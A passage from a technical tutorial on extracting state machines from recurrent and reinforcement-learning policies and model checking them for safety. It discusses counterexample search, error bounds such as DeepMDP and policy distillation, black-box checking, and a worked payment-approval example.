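| 2 | 3 | 8 | 44 |
| 3 | 5 | 5 | 3,945 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 5 | 32 | 4,953 |
| 6 | 11,975 | 318 | 15,084 |
| 7 | 2 | 5 | 33 |

L* adds a state only when the network's outputs require one, so the larger machines are evidence that the smaller ones did not match the network. For six of the seven grammars, random-W found words that the network classified incorrectly. The white-box check found such words only for grammar 6. For most of the others, it returned the grammar's own small automaton, which described the task correctly but did not match the network's behavior.

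The number of states is not a reliable measure of accuracy, though Muškardin treats it as one. If extraction runs out of time, a machine with thousands of states may predict badly on most words, like the 134-state DFA for email addresses. The comparison does show that the other two searches stopped while counterexamples remained.

In a separate run on grammar 3, both black-box methods quickly arrived at the grammar's five-state automaton. Random-W needed 1,428 tests to refute it, and PAC sampling needed 33,929. After that, random-W never needed more than 124 tests to find the next counterexample, and it had reached 431 states after ten rounds. PAC sampling needed over 20,000 tests for each of its next two counterexamples and stopped at 46 states. Guided testing gains its advantage because once a fault is part of the hypothesis, its states become starting points for tests that find further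 faults.

With ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.01, the PAC formula requires only 6,685 words at the third query. A sampler with these settings would most likely have accepted the five-state automaton.

Muškardin and colleagues also used Random-W to test machines that the other methods had accepted, for networks trained on balanced parentheses among the letters a to z. The white-box check had found two counterexamples before accepting its final machine, and Random-W found another in less than five seconds each time. PAC sampling, with ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.01, had also stopped after two counterexamples. Random-W found another after about 166 tests on average, although random words from the sampler's own distribution should need at least 1,000 on average if the machine meets the PAC guarantee.

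A second guided method was faster still. It walks through the hypothesis and picks mostly symbols that lead to a different state. In the parentheses task, letters don't change the state, so the method picks mostly brackets, and it refuted the PAC machine within 14 tests each time.

The same preference would work badly on the payment policy, because in the two-state hypothesis a request without approval leads back to the same state. If the method chose such symbols only 20% of the time, split evenly between n and r, the chance of four requests in a row would be one in 10,000, compared with one in 81 under uniform sampling. A guided test is guided by the hypothesis's mistakes about which events matter, so it makes sense to run undirected tests as well.

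High accuracy on test data is no substitute for this search. *Testing-based Black-box Extraction of Simple Models from RNNs and Transformers* (Muškardin, Tappler and Aichernig, 2023) presents the method that won first place in a 2023 competition on extracting simple models from recurrent networks and transformers. For one network, the method extracted an 18-state machine with an error rate of 0.0002% on the organisers' hidden test set. Stronger testing still found many counterexamples, and including them made the machine much larger. The small machine better summarises what the network usually does and would have been the better competition entry, but a safety check should examine the words it gets wrong.

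### What each stopping rule permits

An analyst looking only for faults can stop at the first confirmed violation, as in the property-directed method by Khmelnitsky and colleagues. To rely on a passed safety check, however, the analyst has to state why the search for counterexamples ended. The statements below assume a deterministic policy and concern only the chosen symbols.

| The search ended because | What one may then say |
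|---|---|
| All words up to length m agreed | The machine is exact for the first m events of any run. |
| The W-method's suite for k extra states passed | The machine is exact if the policy has at most k more states than it. If the policy has more, only the tested words count. |
| The required number of random words agreed | With confidence 1 − δ, the machine is wrong on at most a fraction ε of words from the sampling distribution. |
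| Guided tests found no more counterexamples | Tests from every known state found no difference. There is no limit on the errors that remain. |
| The white-box check found no conflict | The machine agrees with one partition of the network's hidden states. Both may be wrong. |
| Time ran out, or the machine reached a size limit | The machine fits the answers it was built from. Further counterexamples are likely. |

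## Measuring the error of the extracted model

When the search for counterexamples stops, some differences between the machine and the policy usually remain. The value of a safety check on the machine depends on how large these differences are and where they occur.

### What "close" can mean

The simplest measure is how often the machine and the policy disagree on words drawn from some distribution, which a PAC guarantee bounds. It counts harmless and dangerous disagreements alike. The two-state payment machine disagrees with the flawed policy on about one in ten random words of twenty symbols, and all of those words contain an unapproved payment. The same machine disagrees on about half of such random words with a policy that wrongly refuses to pay after two approvals in a row but is otherwise correct. Yet checking the machine gives the correct verdict of "safe" for this second policy, because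 a refusal can't break the rule.

For a random policy, one compares the probabilities of its actions after the same history. The usual measure is total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions P and Q give to any set of outcomes:

d(P, Q) = max over A of |P(A) − Q(A)| = ½ Σₓ |P(x) − Q(x)|.

If the policy pays one unapproved request in 1,000 and the machine pays none, the distance after such a request is 0.001. Comparing only the most likely actions would show no difference, even if the policy paid 40% of such requests.

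A safety claim needs a bound on the difference between the policy's probability of reaching an unsafe state and the extracted machine's. The usual method is to bound the distance between the policy and the machine at each step, then work out what that implies for whole runs. An analyst could instead estimate the policy's probability directly by running it many times, but then the machine would add nothing to the estimate.

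### How errors add up over a run

Suppose that after every history, the policy's distribution over its next output is within ε of the machine's in total variation, and that both face the same environment. Two random draws whose distributions are within ε can be arranged so that they differ with probability at most ε. So we can run the policy and the machine side by side, and as long as their histories are identical, the chance that they part at the next step is at most ε. They stay together for H steps with probability at least (1 − ε)^H, and while they are together, either both are safe or neither is. Their probabilities of an unsafe event within H steps therefore differ by at most

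1 − (1 − ε)^H ≤ Hε.

With ε = 0.001 and H = 50, this bound is about 0.05. If the model checker finds a risk of 0.01 in the machine, the policy's risk may be as high as 0.06. Certifying that the policy's risk is at most 0.02 would require an ε of 0.0002. For a task of 500 actions, an ε of 0.001 allows a difference of 0.39. If the environment model is also learned, its error per step has to be added to ε.

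Bian and Abate (2017), in *On the Relationship between Bisimulation and Trace Equivalence*, prove this bound for Markov chains and show that no smaller bound holds in general. In their worst case, one state never leads to a given event, while another leads to it with probability ε at every step. This case matters most for a safety check, since it describes a policy with a small constant rate of unsafe actions and a machine in which that rate has been rounded down to zero. *Sound approximate and asymptotic probabilistic bisimulations for PCTL* (2021) finds the same linear growth for properties written in PCTL, a logic for statements about the probability of events.

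The bound can be useful when ε is small and the horizon is short. Bian and Abate model the weather at a resort, where the chance of rain depends on humidity, which varies continuously. They divide humidity into 1,000 bands and compute the probability of two rainy days in a row within the next three days. The finite model gives 36.54%, with a stated error of at most 0.3 percentage points, and the exact answer is 36.58%. They could derive ε because they had written the equations for the weather. For a black-box policy, an analyst can only estimate ε from runs.

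Without a time limit, the guarantee no longer holds. In *A Spectrum of Approximate Probabilistic Bisimulations*, Spork, Baier and colleagues (2024) give an example of three states that are within ε of each other, for any ε above zero, but whose probabilities of eventually reaching a goal are 0, ½ and 1, because a chance of ε per step can become a certainty in the long run. They also report a remedy by Haesaert and colleagues, who give a separate label to the states that cannot reach the goal. The probabilities then differ by at most ε times the expected number of steps until a run reaches either the goal or one of the labelled states. If the "goal" is an unsafe state and an agent's tasks end after 50 steps on average, the bound for an ε of 0.001 is again 0.05.

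Small tolerances can also add up across states. Spork and colleagues describe a chain of states in which each differs from the next by only 1/n, but the first never moves to a certain state and the last always does. With a tolerance of 0.01, a learner that merges neighbouring states could follow a hundred such steps and merge two states with opposite behaviour.

### Why an average is not enough

The derivation requires the distance to be at most ε after every history, but tests measure an average. If the average distance is ε and a state accounts for a fraction f of all visits, the distance in that state can be as high as ε/f. With an average of 0.001, the machine can be completely wrong about a state that the policy visits once in 1,000 steps.

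An average still supports claims about runs like those it was measured on. Along the policy's own runs, the probability that the policy and the machine diverge within H steps is at most the sum of the average distances between them at those steps. In the traffic where a tenth of messages are payment requests, the two-state payment machine is wrong on about one event in 20,000, so the chance of an unapproved payment within 50 events should be at most about 0.0025. The actual chance is 0.0024. But a client who sends four requests in a row to a freshly started policy gets an unapproved payment every time, which the machine's 99.995% accuracy on ordinary traffic does not predict.

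Testing every state of the machine equally often gives a separate error estimate for each state, but each estimate is still an average over all the histories that the machine treats as that state. In the two-state machine, "not approved" stands for the empty history and for r, rr and rrr. An analyst could start from the empty history 10,000 times, send one request each time and never see an error, because the fault appears only after rrr. To get a bound for every history, the analyst needs a reason to believe that the merged histories behave alike.

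### Models that err on the safe side

An over-approximation of a policy is a model that contains every behaviour of the policy and possibly others. If no run of the model is unsafe, no run of the policy is either, so a "safe" verdict on the model also holds for the policy, without any allowance for error. A violation in the model may be spurious, however, because the policy may not have that behaviour. An under-approximation contains only behaviour that the policy has, so any violation in it is real, but a "safe" verdict may not hold for the policy. The recorded runs are an under-approximation, and finding no violation in them does not prove that other runs are safe.

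A learned machine generally neither over-approximates nor under-approximates the policy. On rrrr, the two-state payment machine and the flawed policy each have a behaviour that the other lacks. A deterministic Mealy machine allows just one sequence of outputs for each input word, so it can over-approximate a deterministic policy only by matching it exactly. A looser model has to leave some outputs open. It could, for example, refuse the first three unapproved requests in a row and allow either answer to any that follow. This model includes all the behaviour of the flawed policy. When combined with the billing client that never sends more than three requests in a row, it passes the check, so the policy does too.

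The hard part is proving that the model contains the policy, which finite testing of a black box can't do.

For a random policy, a one-sided model gives each transition a range of probabilities, and the model checker uses the worst values in the ranges. Suppose the policy refused all 1,000 unapproved requests it received in some state. A machine that copies the observed frequency gives an unapproved payment a probability of zero. A 95% confidence range extends from zero to 0.003, and at the upper end, 50 such requests have a 14% chance of producing at least one unapproved payment. The model with ranges is an over-approximation only with a certain confidence, and only if the policy behaves the same way after every history that the state represents.

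### DeepMDP's two losses

One method for reinforcement-learning policies in continuous environments learns a finite model and bounds its error at the same time. It builds on bisimulation, the probabilistic counterpart of the equivalence between histories that defines the smallest exact machine. Two states of an MDP are bisimilar if they have the same labels and rewards and if, for each action, they have the same probability of moving to each class of bisimilar states. In the video game Asteroids, two screens that differ only in the asteroids' colours are bisimilar. Merging bisimilar states doesn't change the probability of reaching an unsafe one. But exact bisimilarity is too strict for learned models, because even a tiny change in one probability can break it.

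Gelada, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *DeepMDP*, replace this yes-or-no condition with two losses. An encoder φ maps each state s of the environment to a latent state φ(s), which is a compressed description of it. A latent model then predicts the reward R̄ and the distribution P̄ of the next latent state. For a state s and an action a, the losses are

L_R(s, a) = |R(s, a) − R̄(φ(s), a)|

L_P(s, a) = W(φP(· | s, a), P̄(· | φ(s), a)).

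L_R is the error in the predicted reward. L_P compares the predicted distribution with φP, the distribution that results from taking a real step in the environment and encoding the result. W is the Wasserstein distance, the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other, where work is the amount of probability moved times the distance it moves. If the latent states are discrete and all distance one apart, W is the total variation distance.

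The losses bound the error in a policy's value, which is its expected total reward when a reward t steps ahead counts γ^t times its size. The discount factor γ is a number below one. Let Δ be the largest difference between the value in the environment and the value in the model. One step contributes at most L_R through the reward and γK·L_P through the wrong distribution over next states, where K limits how much the value changes per unit of distance between latent states. After that step the same problem starts again, discounted by γ. So Δ ≤ L_R + γK·L_P + γΔ, and therefore

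Δ ≤ (L_R + γK·L_P) / (1 − γ).

The factor 1/(1 − γ) plays the role of the horizon H. It is 100 for γ = 0.99.

This bound holds for every state if L_R and L_P are the largest losses anywhere, which Gelada and colleagues call global losses. They consider these infeasible to measure in large tasks, where data from many regions is often missing. Local losses are averages over the states and actions that occur when the policy runs, and with them the same formula bounds only the average difference in value. For two particular states with the same latent state, the values can differ by at most this bound multiplied by 1/f₁ + 1/f₂, where f₁ and f₂ are the fractions of steps the policy spends in each state. If the policy spends one step in 1,000 in each, the factor is 2,000.

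### A finite model and a distilled policy

DeepMDP's latent states are continuous, so a model checker for finite systems can't search them. Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez (2021), in *Distillation of RL Policies with Formal Guarantees via Variational Abstraction*, make them discrete. They take a policy already trained by reinforcement learning and run it in an environment whose equations they treat as unknown. They then train a variational autoencoder on the recorded transitions. This network learns to compress its input into a short code and reconstruct the input from it. Each code is a latent state of 9 to 16 bits, so there are 512 to 65,536 possible latent states. They reserve some bits for labels such as "unsafe", so no latent state represents both safe and unsafe states.

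The training also produces a distilled policy, which imitates the original but chooses its action from the code alone. One can run it in the environment, by encoding each state first, or in the latent model. For the discounted probability of reaching a labelled state, such as an unsafe one, the average difference between the two is at most

γL_P / (1 − γ).

Computing L_P exactly would require many samples of the next state from each state, so Delgrange and colleagues estimate an upper bound from a single long run. At each step they compute one minus the latent model's probability for the latent state that came next, and they average the results. With probability at least 1 − δ, the average is within ε of its true value after ln(4/δ)/(2ε²) steps, however large the environment is. With their settings of ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.005, this takes about 33,400 steps.

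The estimate can be far above the real loss. If an action leads to either of two latent states with equal probability and the model predicts those probabilities exactly, the loss is zero, but the estimate is ½. Even a deterministic environment can look random after compression. For example, a slowly moving car may stay in the same latent state for several steps, and the latent model can only give the probability that it leaves at each step.

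### How tight the bounds were

The 2021 experiments covered five standard control tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, driving a car up a hill, swinging up a two-link arm, swinging up a pendulum, and landing a spacecraft. The distilled policies eventually earned about as much reward as the originals, and most estimates of the transition loss ended between 0.2 and 0.6.

However, the autoencoder was hard to train. It tended to map every input to one or a few latent states, and its training objective was only a proxy for the losses in the bounds. Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez (2023), in *Wasserstein Auto-encoded MDPs*, put the losses directly into the objective, which made distillation up to ten times faster. They also corrected the latent model, which had predicted each bit of the next state independently. In one of their examples, a run should move to the goal with probability ½ and otherwise to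 one of two unsafe states. With independent bits, the probability of the goal state falls to 3/16, and the model gives positive probability to nonexistent states that are both goal and unsafe.

They then checked how likely each distilled policy was to fail before the end of an episode, using γ = 0.99. Failure meant, for example, that the pole fell over or the car didn't reach its goal. The last column below multiplies their bound on the transition loss by γ/(1 − γ) = 99.

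| Task | Latent states | Transition loss, at most | Discounted failure probability in the model | Resulting bound on its error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pole on a cart | 512 | 0.40 | 0.032 | 40 |
| Car on a hill | 1,024 | 0.38 | 0 | 38 |
| Two-link arm | 8,192 | 0.65 | 0.002 | 64 |
| Spacecraft landing | 16,384 | 0.13 | 0.070 | 13 |
| Pendulum | 8,192 | 0.54 | 0.035 | 53 |

Two probabilities can't differ by more than one, so none of these bounds rules anything out. Limiting the error to 0.05 would require a transition loss of about 0.0005, some 260 times lower than the best figure in the table. The loss would also have to be estimated much more precisely, because a tolerance of 0.01 in the estimate alone adds 0.99 to the bound. Reducing that 0.99 to 0.05 would take about 13 million sampled steps, which is possible only with a fast simulator.

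The bound is also an average over the states the policy visits, while the failure probabilities in the table are for the start of an episode. A policy visits its starting state once per episode, so a bound for that state alone is larger by a factor of the average episode length. Discounting also makes late failures count for less. At γ = 0.99, a failure after 200 steps has a weight of 0.13. If all the failures in the pole task came that late, the value of 0.032 would mean a failure probability of about 24%.

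A model can be good even if its error bound is useless. Delgrange and colleagues also compared each distilled policy's average discounted return in the environment with its return in the latent model. The two differed by 0.04 for the spacecraft and by between 2.2 and 4.3 for the other tasks. If rewards were scaled to between −½ and ½, as the theory assumes, returns can range from −50 to 50, so the models predicted average performance fairly well. However, similar returns are weak evidence about rare failures. In practice, the papers show that one can build a checkable model of a continuous task and estimate its quality, but the guarantee is too weak to show that a policy that is safe in the model is also safe in the environment.

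Even a tight bound would cover only the distilled policy. The original may choose different actions in two states that share a code, while the distilled policy has to treat them alike. Delgrange and colleagues suggest that this sometimes makes the distilled policy more robust, in which case it could pass a check that the original would fail. To benefit from the guarantee, one has to deploy the distilled policy, even if it performs worse than the original. Distillation was laborious for policies that are very sensitive to noise, such as policies for simulated robots. Both papers also assume memoryless policies, so for a recurrent network the hidden vector would have to become part of the state.

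### When the runs change

Every estimate in this section depends on the runs it was measured on. When payment requests rise from a tenth of the traffic to a third, the error rate of the two-state payment machine becomes 111 times higher, although neither the machine nor the policy has changed.

If no word is more than c times as likely in the new traffic as in the old, the error rate on words rises by a factor of at most c. But c grows exponentially with the length of the words. In this example, a single request becomes 3.3 times as likely, four requests in a row become 123 times as likely, and twenty in a row become about 29 billion times as likely. An error rate measured on long runs therefore gives almost no guarantee after even a moderate change in traffic.

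Retraining the policy changes the runs as well. In *Deep SPI*, Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke (2025) study this problem for latent models that an agent uses to improve its own policy. In one example, a model predicts a reward of 20 in a region where the real rewards are negative. The old policy almost never goes there, so the mistake barely affects the average loss, but the best policy according to the model goes straight to that region. They also show how a change of policy can invalidate a merged state. In a small maze, two cells look equivalent as long as the agent always moves right, but moving up brings a large reward in one cell and a much larger penalty in the other. A standard learning algorithm gave both cells nearly the same latent representation and never learned to move up.

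Their remedy is to change the policy only a little at a time. Let D be the largest factor by which the new policy raises the probability of any action, and let ℓ be the average episode length under the old policy. Using losses measured on the old policy's runs, the new policy's expected return in the model differs from its return in the environment by at most

ℓ · (L_R/γ + K·L_P) / (1/D − γ),

provided that D is below 1/γ. For γ = 0.99, no action may become more than about 1% more likely, so a probability of 50% may rise to 50.5% at most. On 57 Atari games, their method matched or exceeded a standard algorithm and DeepMDP in reward, with lower transition losses. "Safe" in this paper means that the new policy earns no less than the old one, apart from a bounded error, and the experiments measured game scores rather than checking for unsafe states.

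Reusing a policy in a new place raises the same difficulty. *Composing Reinforcement Learning Policies, with Formal Guarantees* (2024) trains four latent policies, one for leaving a room in each direction, and reports a PAC bound on each one's transition loss. The agent combines these policies to cross larger maps made of similar rooms. The adversaries' positions when the agent enters a room are unknown during training because they depend on the agent's route. The method estimates the conditions at each entrance separately by exploring the larger map with randomly chosen policies. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026), which cites DeepMDP and both distillation papers, also deals with agents outside static environments.

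For a deployed agent, the distribution of runs can change without retraining, for example when a client's retry limit rises or an attacker starts choosing the inputs. An error estimate should therefore come with a description of the runs used to measure it, and an analyst has to measure the error again when conditions change.

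## Model checking the machine and confirming violations

Once an analyst has a machine, checking it against a safety property takes little time. In the product of the payment machine and its property automaton, the model checker meets only these pairs before it reaches the bad state B (V means that a valid approval is in force, and N that none is):

| Pair | on n | on a | on r |
|---|---|---|---|
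| (U0, N) | (U0, N) | (A, V) | (U1, N) |
| (U1, N) | (U0, N) | (A, V) | (U2, N) |
| (U2, N) | (U0, N) | (A, V) | (A, N) |
| (A, N) | (U0, N) | (A, V) | (U0, B) |
| (A, V) | (U0, N) | (A, V) | (U0, N) |

The search is breadth-first. It follows every symbol from each new pair and records the pair and symbol that led to each pair it discovers. After at most 15 transitions it reaches (U0, B), and tracing the records back gives the word rrrr. Because the search reaches the nearest pairs first, it always returns a shortest violation.

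### Replaying the word

So far, rrrr has been shown to violate the property only in the machine. To confirm the violation, the analyst resets the policy, sends four requests, and feeds the policy's actual outputs to the property automaton. The policy refuses three times and then pays, so the violation is real even if the rest of the machine is inaccurate. If the policy is deterministic, one replay is enough.

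A replay can also show that the machine is wrong. The three-state machine built by dividing the hidden value into three intervals pays the third request in a row, so the checker returns rrr. The policy refuses all three requests, so the violation is spurious and rrr is a counterexample to the machine. If L* adds the suffixes of rrr as columns, it finds all four states, and the next check returns rrrr, which is a real violation.

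Sometimes the policy departs from the machine's prediction but still violates the property in a different way. The word is then both a violation and a counterexample to the machine, so the analyst should compare the outputs with the property as well as with the prediction. The analyst should also try several concrete inputs for each symbol before dismissing a violation as spurious. For example, a policy that pays only small requests without approval would refuse a request for 5,000 euros in a replay, even though the violation is real.

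If the search finds no bad pair, as with the two-state payment machine, there is nothing to replay, so the verdict depends entirely on the machine.

### Black-box checking

A model checker can search every intermediate hypothesis, so an analyst doesn't have to finish learning the machine before checking it. In *Black Box Checking*, Peled, Vardi and Yannakakis (1999) proposed checking each hypothesis as soon as the learner produces it. If the check finds a violation, they run it on the system, which either confirms the violation or yields a counterexample to the hypothesis. They test whether a hypothesis matches the system only after it passes the check, using the W-method and increasing the assumed number of states by one at a time, up to a limit of n.

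Suppose the system has l states and p input symbols, and the limit on its size is n states. Leaving out smaller factors, the work needed to find an existing error grows like p^l. Concluding that there is no error adds work that grows like p^(n−l+1), because the tests have to rule out every larger system up to the limit. For the payment policy, with four states, three symbols and a limit of twelve states, p^(n−l+1) is 19,683. With 20 symbols it is about 500 billion.

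Every method takes exponential time in the worst case. Peled and colleagues prove this with a machine that works like a combination lock. One particular sequence of n − 1 symbols leads to the error, and any wrong symbol sends the machine back to the start. A tester who leaves out one sequence can't distinguish a safe system from a lock that opens on that sequence. They also prove that for almost all randomly generated machines, a test of polynomial length finds any existing error. But a trained policy isn't a random machine, and an attacker may be looking for the kind of sequence that leads to the error in a combination lock.

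If the number of states has no known limit, the procedure can run for as long as time permits. Any safety violation it finds is still real. If it finds none, either the system is correct, or both the system and its shortest violation exceed a bound that depends on the time spent.

Black-box checking also covers properties such as "every approved invoice is eventually paid", but violations of these are harder to confirm. Such a violation is an infinite run, which the checker returns as a beginning followed by a loop. If the system has at most n states and completes the loop n + 1 times, it must have been in the same state twice at the same point in the loop, so it could repeat the loop forever. Without a limit on the number of states, no finite replay can confirm the violation.

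### Property-directed verification

Khmelnitsky and colleagues adapted black-box checking to recurrent networks that accept or reject words. Let R be the set of words that the network accepts, H the set that the hypothesis accepts, and A the set that the specification allows the network to accept. Property-directed verification repeats these steps:

1. L* queries the network and proposes a hypothesis.
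2. A model checker tests whether H is contained in A. If it isn't, the checker returns a word that the hypothesis accepts and the specification forbids.
3. The network runs on that word. If it accepts, the method reports a violation and stops. If it rejects, the word goes back to L* as a counterexample.
4. If H is contained in A, the method looks for random words that the network accepts and the hypothesis rejects. Any such word goes back to L*. If there are none in the sample, the method reports that the network satisfies the specification.

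This report comes with a PAC guarantee. Once the model checker has shown that the hypothesis accepts no forbidden word, the network and the hypothesis must disagree on every forbidden word that the network accepts. In symbols,

R \ A ⊆ R \ H,

where the backslash means "without". If random testing shows with confidence 1 − γ that a word falls in R \ H with probability below ε, the same bound holds for violations. Words that the hypothesis accepts and the network rejects don't matter, so the hypothesis can be a very rough over-approximation.

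But testing random words directly against the specification would give the same guarantee without a hypothesis. Learning a machine is meant to find violations faster, and it doesn't make a "safe" verdict any stronger here.

The 2020 paper swaps the error and confidence parameters in its formula for the number of random words. It gives ln(2/ε)/(2γ²), but Hoeffding's inequality, which the proof uses, requires ln(2/γ)/(2ε²). The journal version, *Analysis of recurrent neural networks via property-directed verification of surrogate models* (Khmelnitsky, Neider and colleagues, 2022), corrects the formula in the algorithm but not in the proof. The experiments are unaffected because they set both parameters to 0.0005.

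Another gap in the proof is that it considers only the last round of random testing, although the risk of passing a bad hypothesis adds up over the rounds. The implementation avoids this problem by using Angluin's schedule.

### The experiment on 30 networks

In their experiment with 30 networks and 138 specifications, Khmelnitsky and colleagues trained each network to imitate a random DFA over five letters until it classified more than 95% of its training words correctly. They made the specifications by turning some of each DFA's rejecting states into accepting ones. A network that had learned its language perfectly would therefore satisfy all its specifications, and every violation is a mistake the network made in learning. Each method had ten minutes per specification:

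| | Property-directed | Sampling alone | Extract, then check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time | 21 s | 92 s | 444 s |
| Specifications with a violation found | 109 | 122 | 30 |
| Average membership queries | 28,318 | 286,063 | 3,701,916 |
| Average length of violations | 11 | 111 | 7 |
| Average states in the final machine | 26 | none | 319 |

Extracting the whole machine first was clearly the worst choice. The learner used millions of queries on details of the network's behaviour, even though a rough early hypothesis was often enough to reveal a fault.

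The comparison with sampling is closer than the average times suggest. Sampling found more violations and had a much stricter stopping rule. With both parameters at 0.0005, the formula above requires about 16.6 million words, while Angluin's schedule requires about 16,600 in the first round. At sampling's average speed of 3,100 queries a second, 16.6 million words would take an hour and a half, so the 16 cases where it found nothing probably reached the ten-minute limit. If so, the other 122 cases took only about 25 seconds on average.

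The number of violations found also depends on how the random words in step 4 are chosen. The journal version compares three ways of choosing them, with a limit of 300 seconds per run. Words generated from the hypothesis led to 109 violations, words drawn letter by letter led to 94, and a search guided by the network's own scores, which favoured words the network scored with low confidence, led to 30.

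In a second experiment, seven networks learned to recognise chains of contact between people, as used in tracing an infection. The specification allowed any chain in which each person had met the next at some time. All three methods found violations in every network. Property-directed verification took 0.4 seconds on average and sampling 0.5, but extracting a state machine first took almost eleven minutes. Property-directed verification needed only two-state machines to find its violations, which were chains of just two people who had never met. These are real mistakes, but the valid chains in the training data had between 5 and 15 people, so a chain of two was unlike anything the networks had learned from.

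### From one violation to a family

A machine can also show whether a violation belongs to a larger pattern. For one network, the method found the violation abcee. In the extracted DFA, abce leads back to the state where it started, so the DFA predicts that repeating abce before the final e still produces a violation. Khmelnitsky and colleagues ran the network on abce repeated 1 to 100 times, followed by e, and all 100 words were violations.

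They automated this by splitting each violation into a beginning w₁ and an end w₂, and looking for loops in the product at the pair that w₁ reaches. For each loop ℓ, they tested the words

w₁ ℓⁿ w₂ for n = 1, …, 100

on the network. If more than 20 of the 100 were violations, they counted the loop as a "faulty flow". They found at least one for 81 of the 109 violations. The threshold is lenient, since up to 79 of the words may be harmless, and even 100 violations wouldn't prove that the pattern continues forever.

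In the payment product, the word ar is a loop at (U0, N), so any number of properly approved payments can come before rrrr and the fourth request still succeeds. At (U1, N), the loop nr gives r(nr)ⁿrrr, which shows that requests before the latest invoice don't count. Together these words describe the fault much better than rrrr alone, because they show that four requests in a row trigger it whenever they occur.

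### How much early checking saves

Pellen, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026) report in *Quick Bug Detection through Black-Box Checking* that most applications of automata learning still check only the final machine. They measured how much of a disadvantage this is, using 77 models of real software, including Bluetooth devices, secure-connection protocols and industrial controllers. The models violated their specifications in 310 known ways. Black-box checking found 304 of these in at least one of 50 repetitions, and 278 in an average repetition.

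For 118 of the violations, the full model could also be learned, which allowed a direct comparison of the two approaches. Checking every hypothesis took, on average, 3% of the queries required when learning the full model first, and 53% in the worst case. Across all the violations found, the hypotheses had an average of 17 states when the fault appeared, while the full models averaged 210. One controller had 3,966 states, but hypotheses with about 14 states were enough to find five violated properties.

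Pellen and colleagues also checked the output of every learning and testing run against the specification, which reduced the queries needed to find a violation by about a fifth on average. This would also help with the payment policy. Any test that refutes the two-state hypothesis contains an unapproved payment, so a monitor would report the fault before L* had learned the other two states.

Early checking saves far fewer queries when there is no violation to find. To finish checking a system that satisfied at least one of its properties, black-box checking needed 92% as many queries as full learning on average, and up to 117%, because spurious violations of one property can lead the learner to make extra queries. These figures leave out much of the testing a real policy would need. The systems were simulations of known models, so the experiments could stop testing as soon as the hypothesis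 was correct. With a real policy, nobody knows when that is, and the final round of testing may take the most queries.

In this study, random testing found only 32 of 48 selected violations, even though it could run ten times as many tests as black-box checking had needed queries. With the recurrent networks, random testing had found more faults than the property-directed method. The results probably differ because the networks made mistakes all over their input space, while some of the software had up to 200 inputs and failed only after particular sequences. A well-trained policy with one rare fault is probably more like the software than like those networks.

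An analyst who retrains a policy may not have to extract a new machine from scratch. In later work with Alex Groce, Peled and Yannakakis extended black-box checking to start from an existing model that has become inaccurate, for example because the system has changed. The old machine serves as the first hypothesis, and replaying its violations shows where it needs updating.

### Policies that act at random

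For a random policy, the question is usually whether the probability of a violation is low enough. A typical requirement, in the logic PCTL, is

P≤0.01 [ F≤50 bad ],

which means that the probability of reaching a bad state within 50 steps is at most 1%. PRISM and Storm are the usual tools for checking such formulas. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2024) describes a method that combines an MDP of the environment with a trained policy that acts at random, and passes the resulting model to Storm.

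The calculation works backwards from the bad states. Let xₖ(s) be the probability of reaching a bad state from s within k steps. It is 1 for bad states, x₀ is 0 for all others, and

xₖ(s) = Σ P(s′ | s) · xₖ₋₁(s′),

where the sum runs over all possible next states s′. Suppose the three payment symbols arrive independently and equally often. With one step left, the probability is 1/3 at (A, N), since only a request leads to a bad payment. With two steps left it is 1/9 at (U2, N), and with four left it is 1/81 at the start. After 50 rounds of the calculation, it has risen to about 24% at the start, so the policy fails the requirement. In the traffic where only a tenth of the events are requests, the figure is 0.24% and the same policy passes.

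If an attacker chooses the inputs, there are no probabilities to assign to them. The model checker then treats the inputs as choices in an MDP and takes the largest value at each step instead of the average. For the payment policy, the result is 1 within four steps, because the attacker can send rrrr. The same calculation can find the safest choices. Tappler and colleagues used it this way to decide which actions to block in their gridworlds.

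To confirm that the probability of a violation is too high, the analyst runs the policy many times in the same environment and counts the violations, since a single replay can't show this. If the true probability is 24%, then 100 runs will contain about 24 violations, far more than a 1% limit allows. Probabilities closer to the limit require many more runs. Telling 1.2% from 1% takes roughly 16,000.

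Runs that contradict the machine become new data for the learner. The landing study by Tappler and colleagues improved its environment models in a similar loop. A model checker computed the choice of actions most likely to reach the goal in the current model, the team tried those actions in the real environment, and the new runs went into the next model. The same loop would search for failures if the goal were an unsafe state.

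### Comparing two agents

Even a learned model that isn't accurate enough to support a verdict can also help find failures by guiding tests. Differential testing runs two systems in the same situations and looks for differences, which is useful when nobody can specify the right behaviour exactly. In a 2024 version of the landing study, Tappler and colleagues applied differential testing to pairs of agents trained by deep reinforcement learning.

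The MDP learned from clustered observations divides a continuous environment into a finite set of situations, so the tests can aim to cover all of them rather than only the ones the agents usually meet. These tests revealed significant differences in how often the two agents in a pair failed. The failures come from running the agents themselves, so they are real even where the model is wrong, and a poor model only means that the tests may miss some situations.

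A model checker can use the same MDP to examine individual decisions. The MDP leaves the choice of action open, so the checker can compute the probability of completing the task after each possible action in each state. If an agent chooses an action with a 60% chance of success when another has a 95% chance, that situation is worth testing.

"Failure" has a broad meaning in this work. When driving a car up a hill, for example, an episode fails if the car hasn't reached the top after 200 steps, so an agent that fails more often isn't necessarily more dangerous. *Learning from the Test* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2026) looks for poor decisions without a state machine, by comparing an agent with a second one trained on the first agent's test runs. Both methods miss a fault that the two agents share, because it produces no difference between them. Checking a written safety property would still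 catch the fault if a test triggered it.

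## Replacing a recurrent policy with an extracted controller

A model checker's verdict on an extracted machine may not hold for the policy, because the two can behave differently. One way to avoid this problem is to deploy the machine instead of the network. The model checker then examines the controller that is actually used, and any difference between the machine and the network affects only how well the system performs.

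Suppose L* never tries rrrr on the payment policy and returns the two-state machine. This machine is the correct policy, so the "safe" verdict is true if it replaces the network, but as a model of the network it misses the flaw. The three-state machine pays the third request in a row. That violation is spurious while the network is running, but it would be a real fault if the machine replaced the network. The model checker finds it before anyone deploys the machine.

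Replacing the policy with an extracted machine reduces performance. A machine in which a second approval cancels the first would also pass the check, but it would reject legitimate requests.

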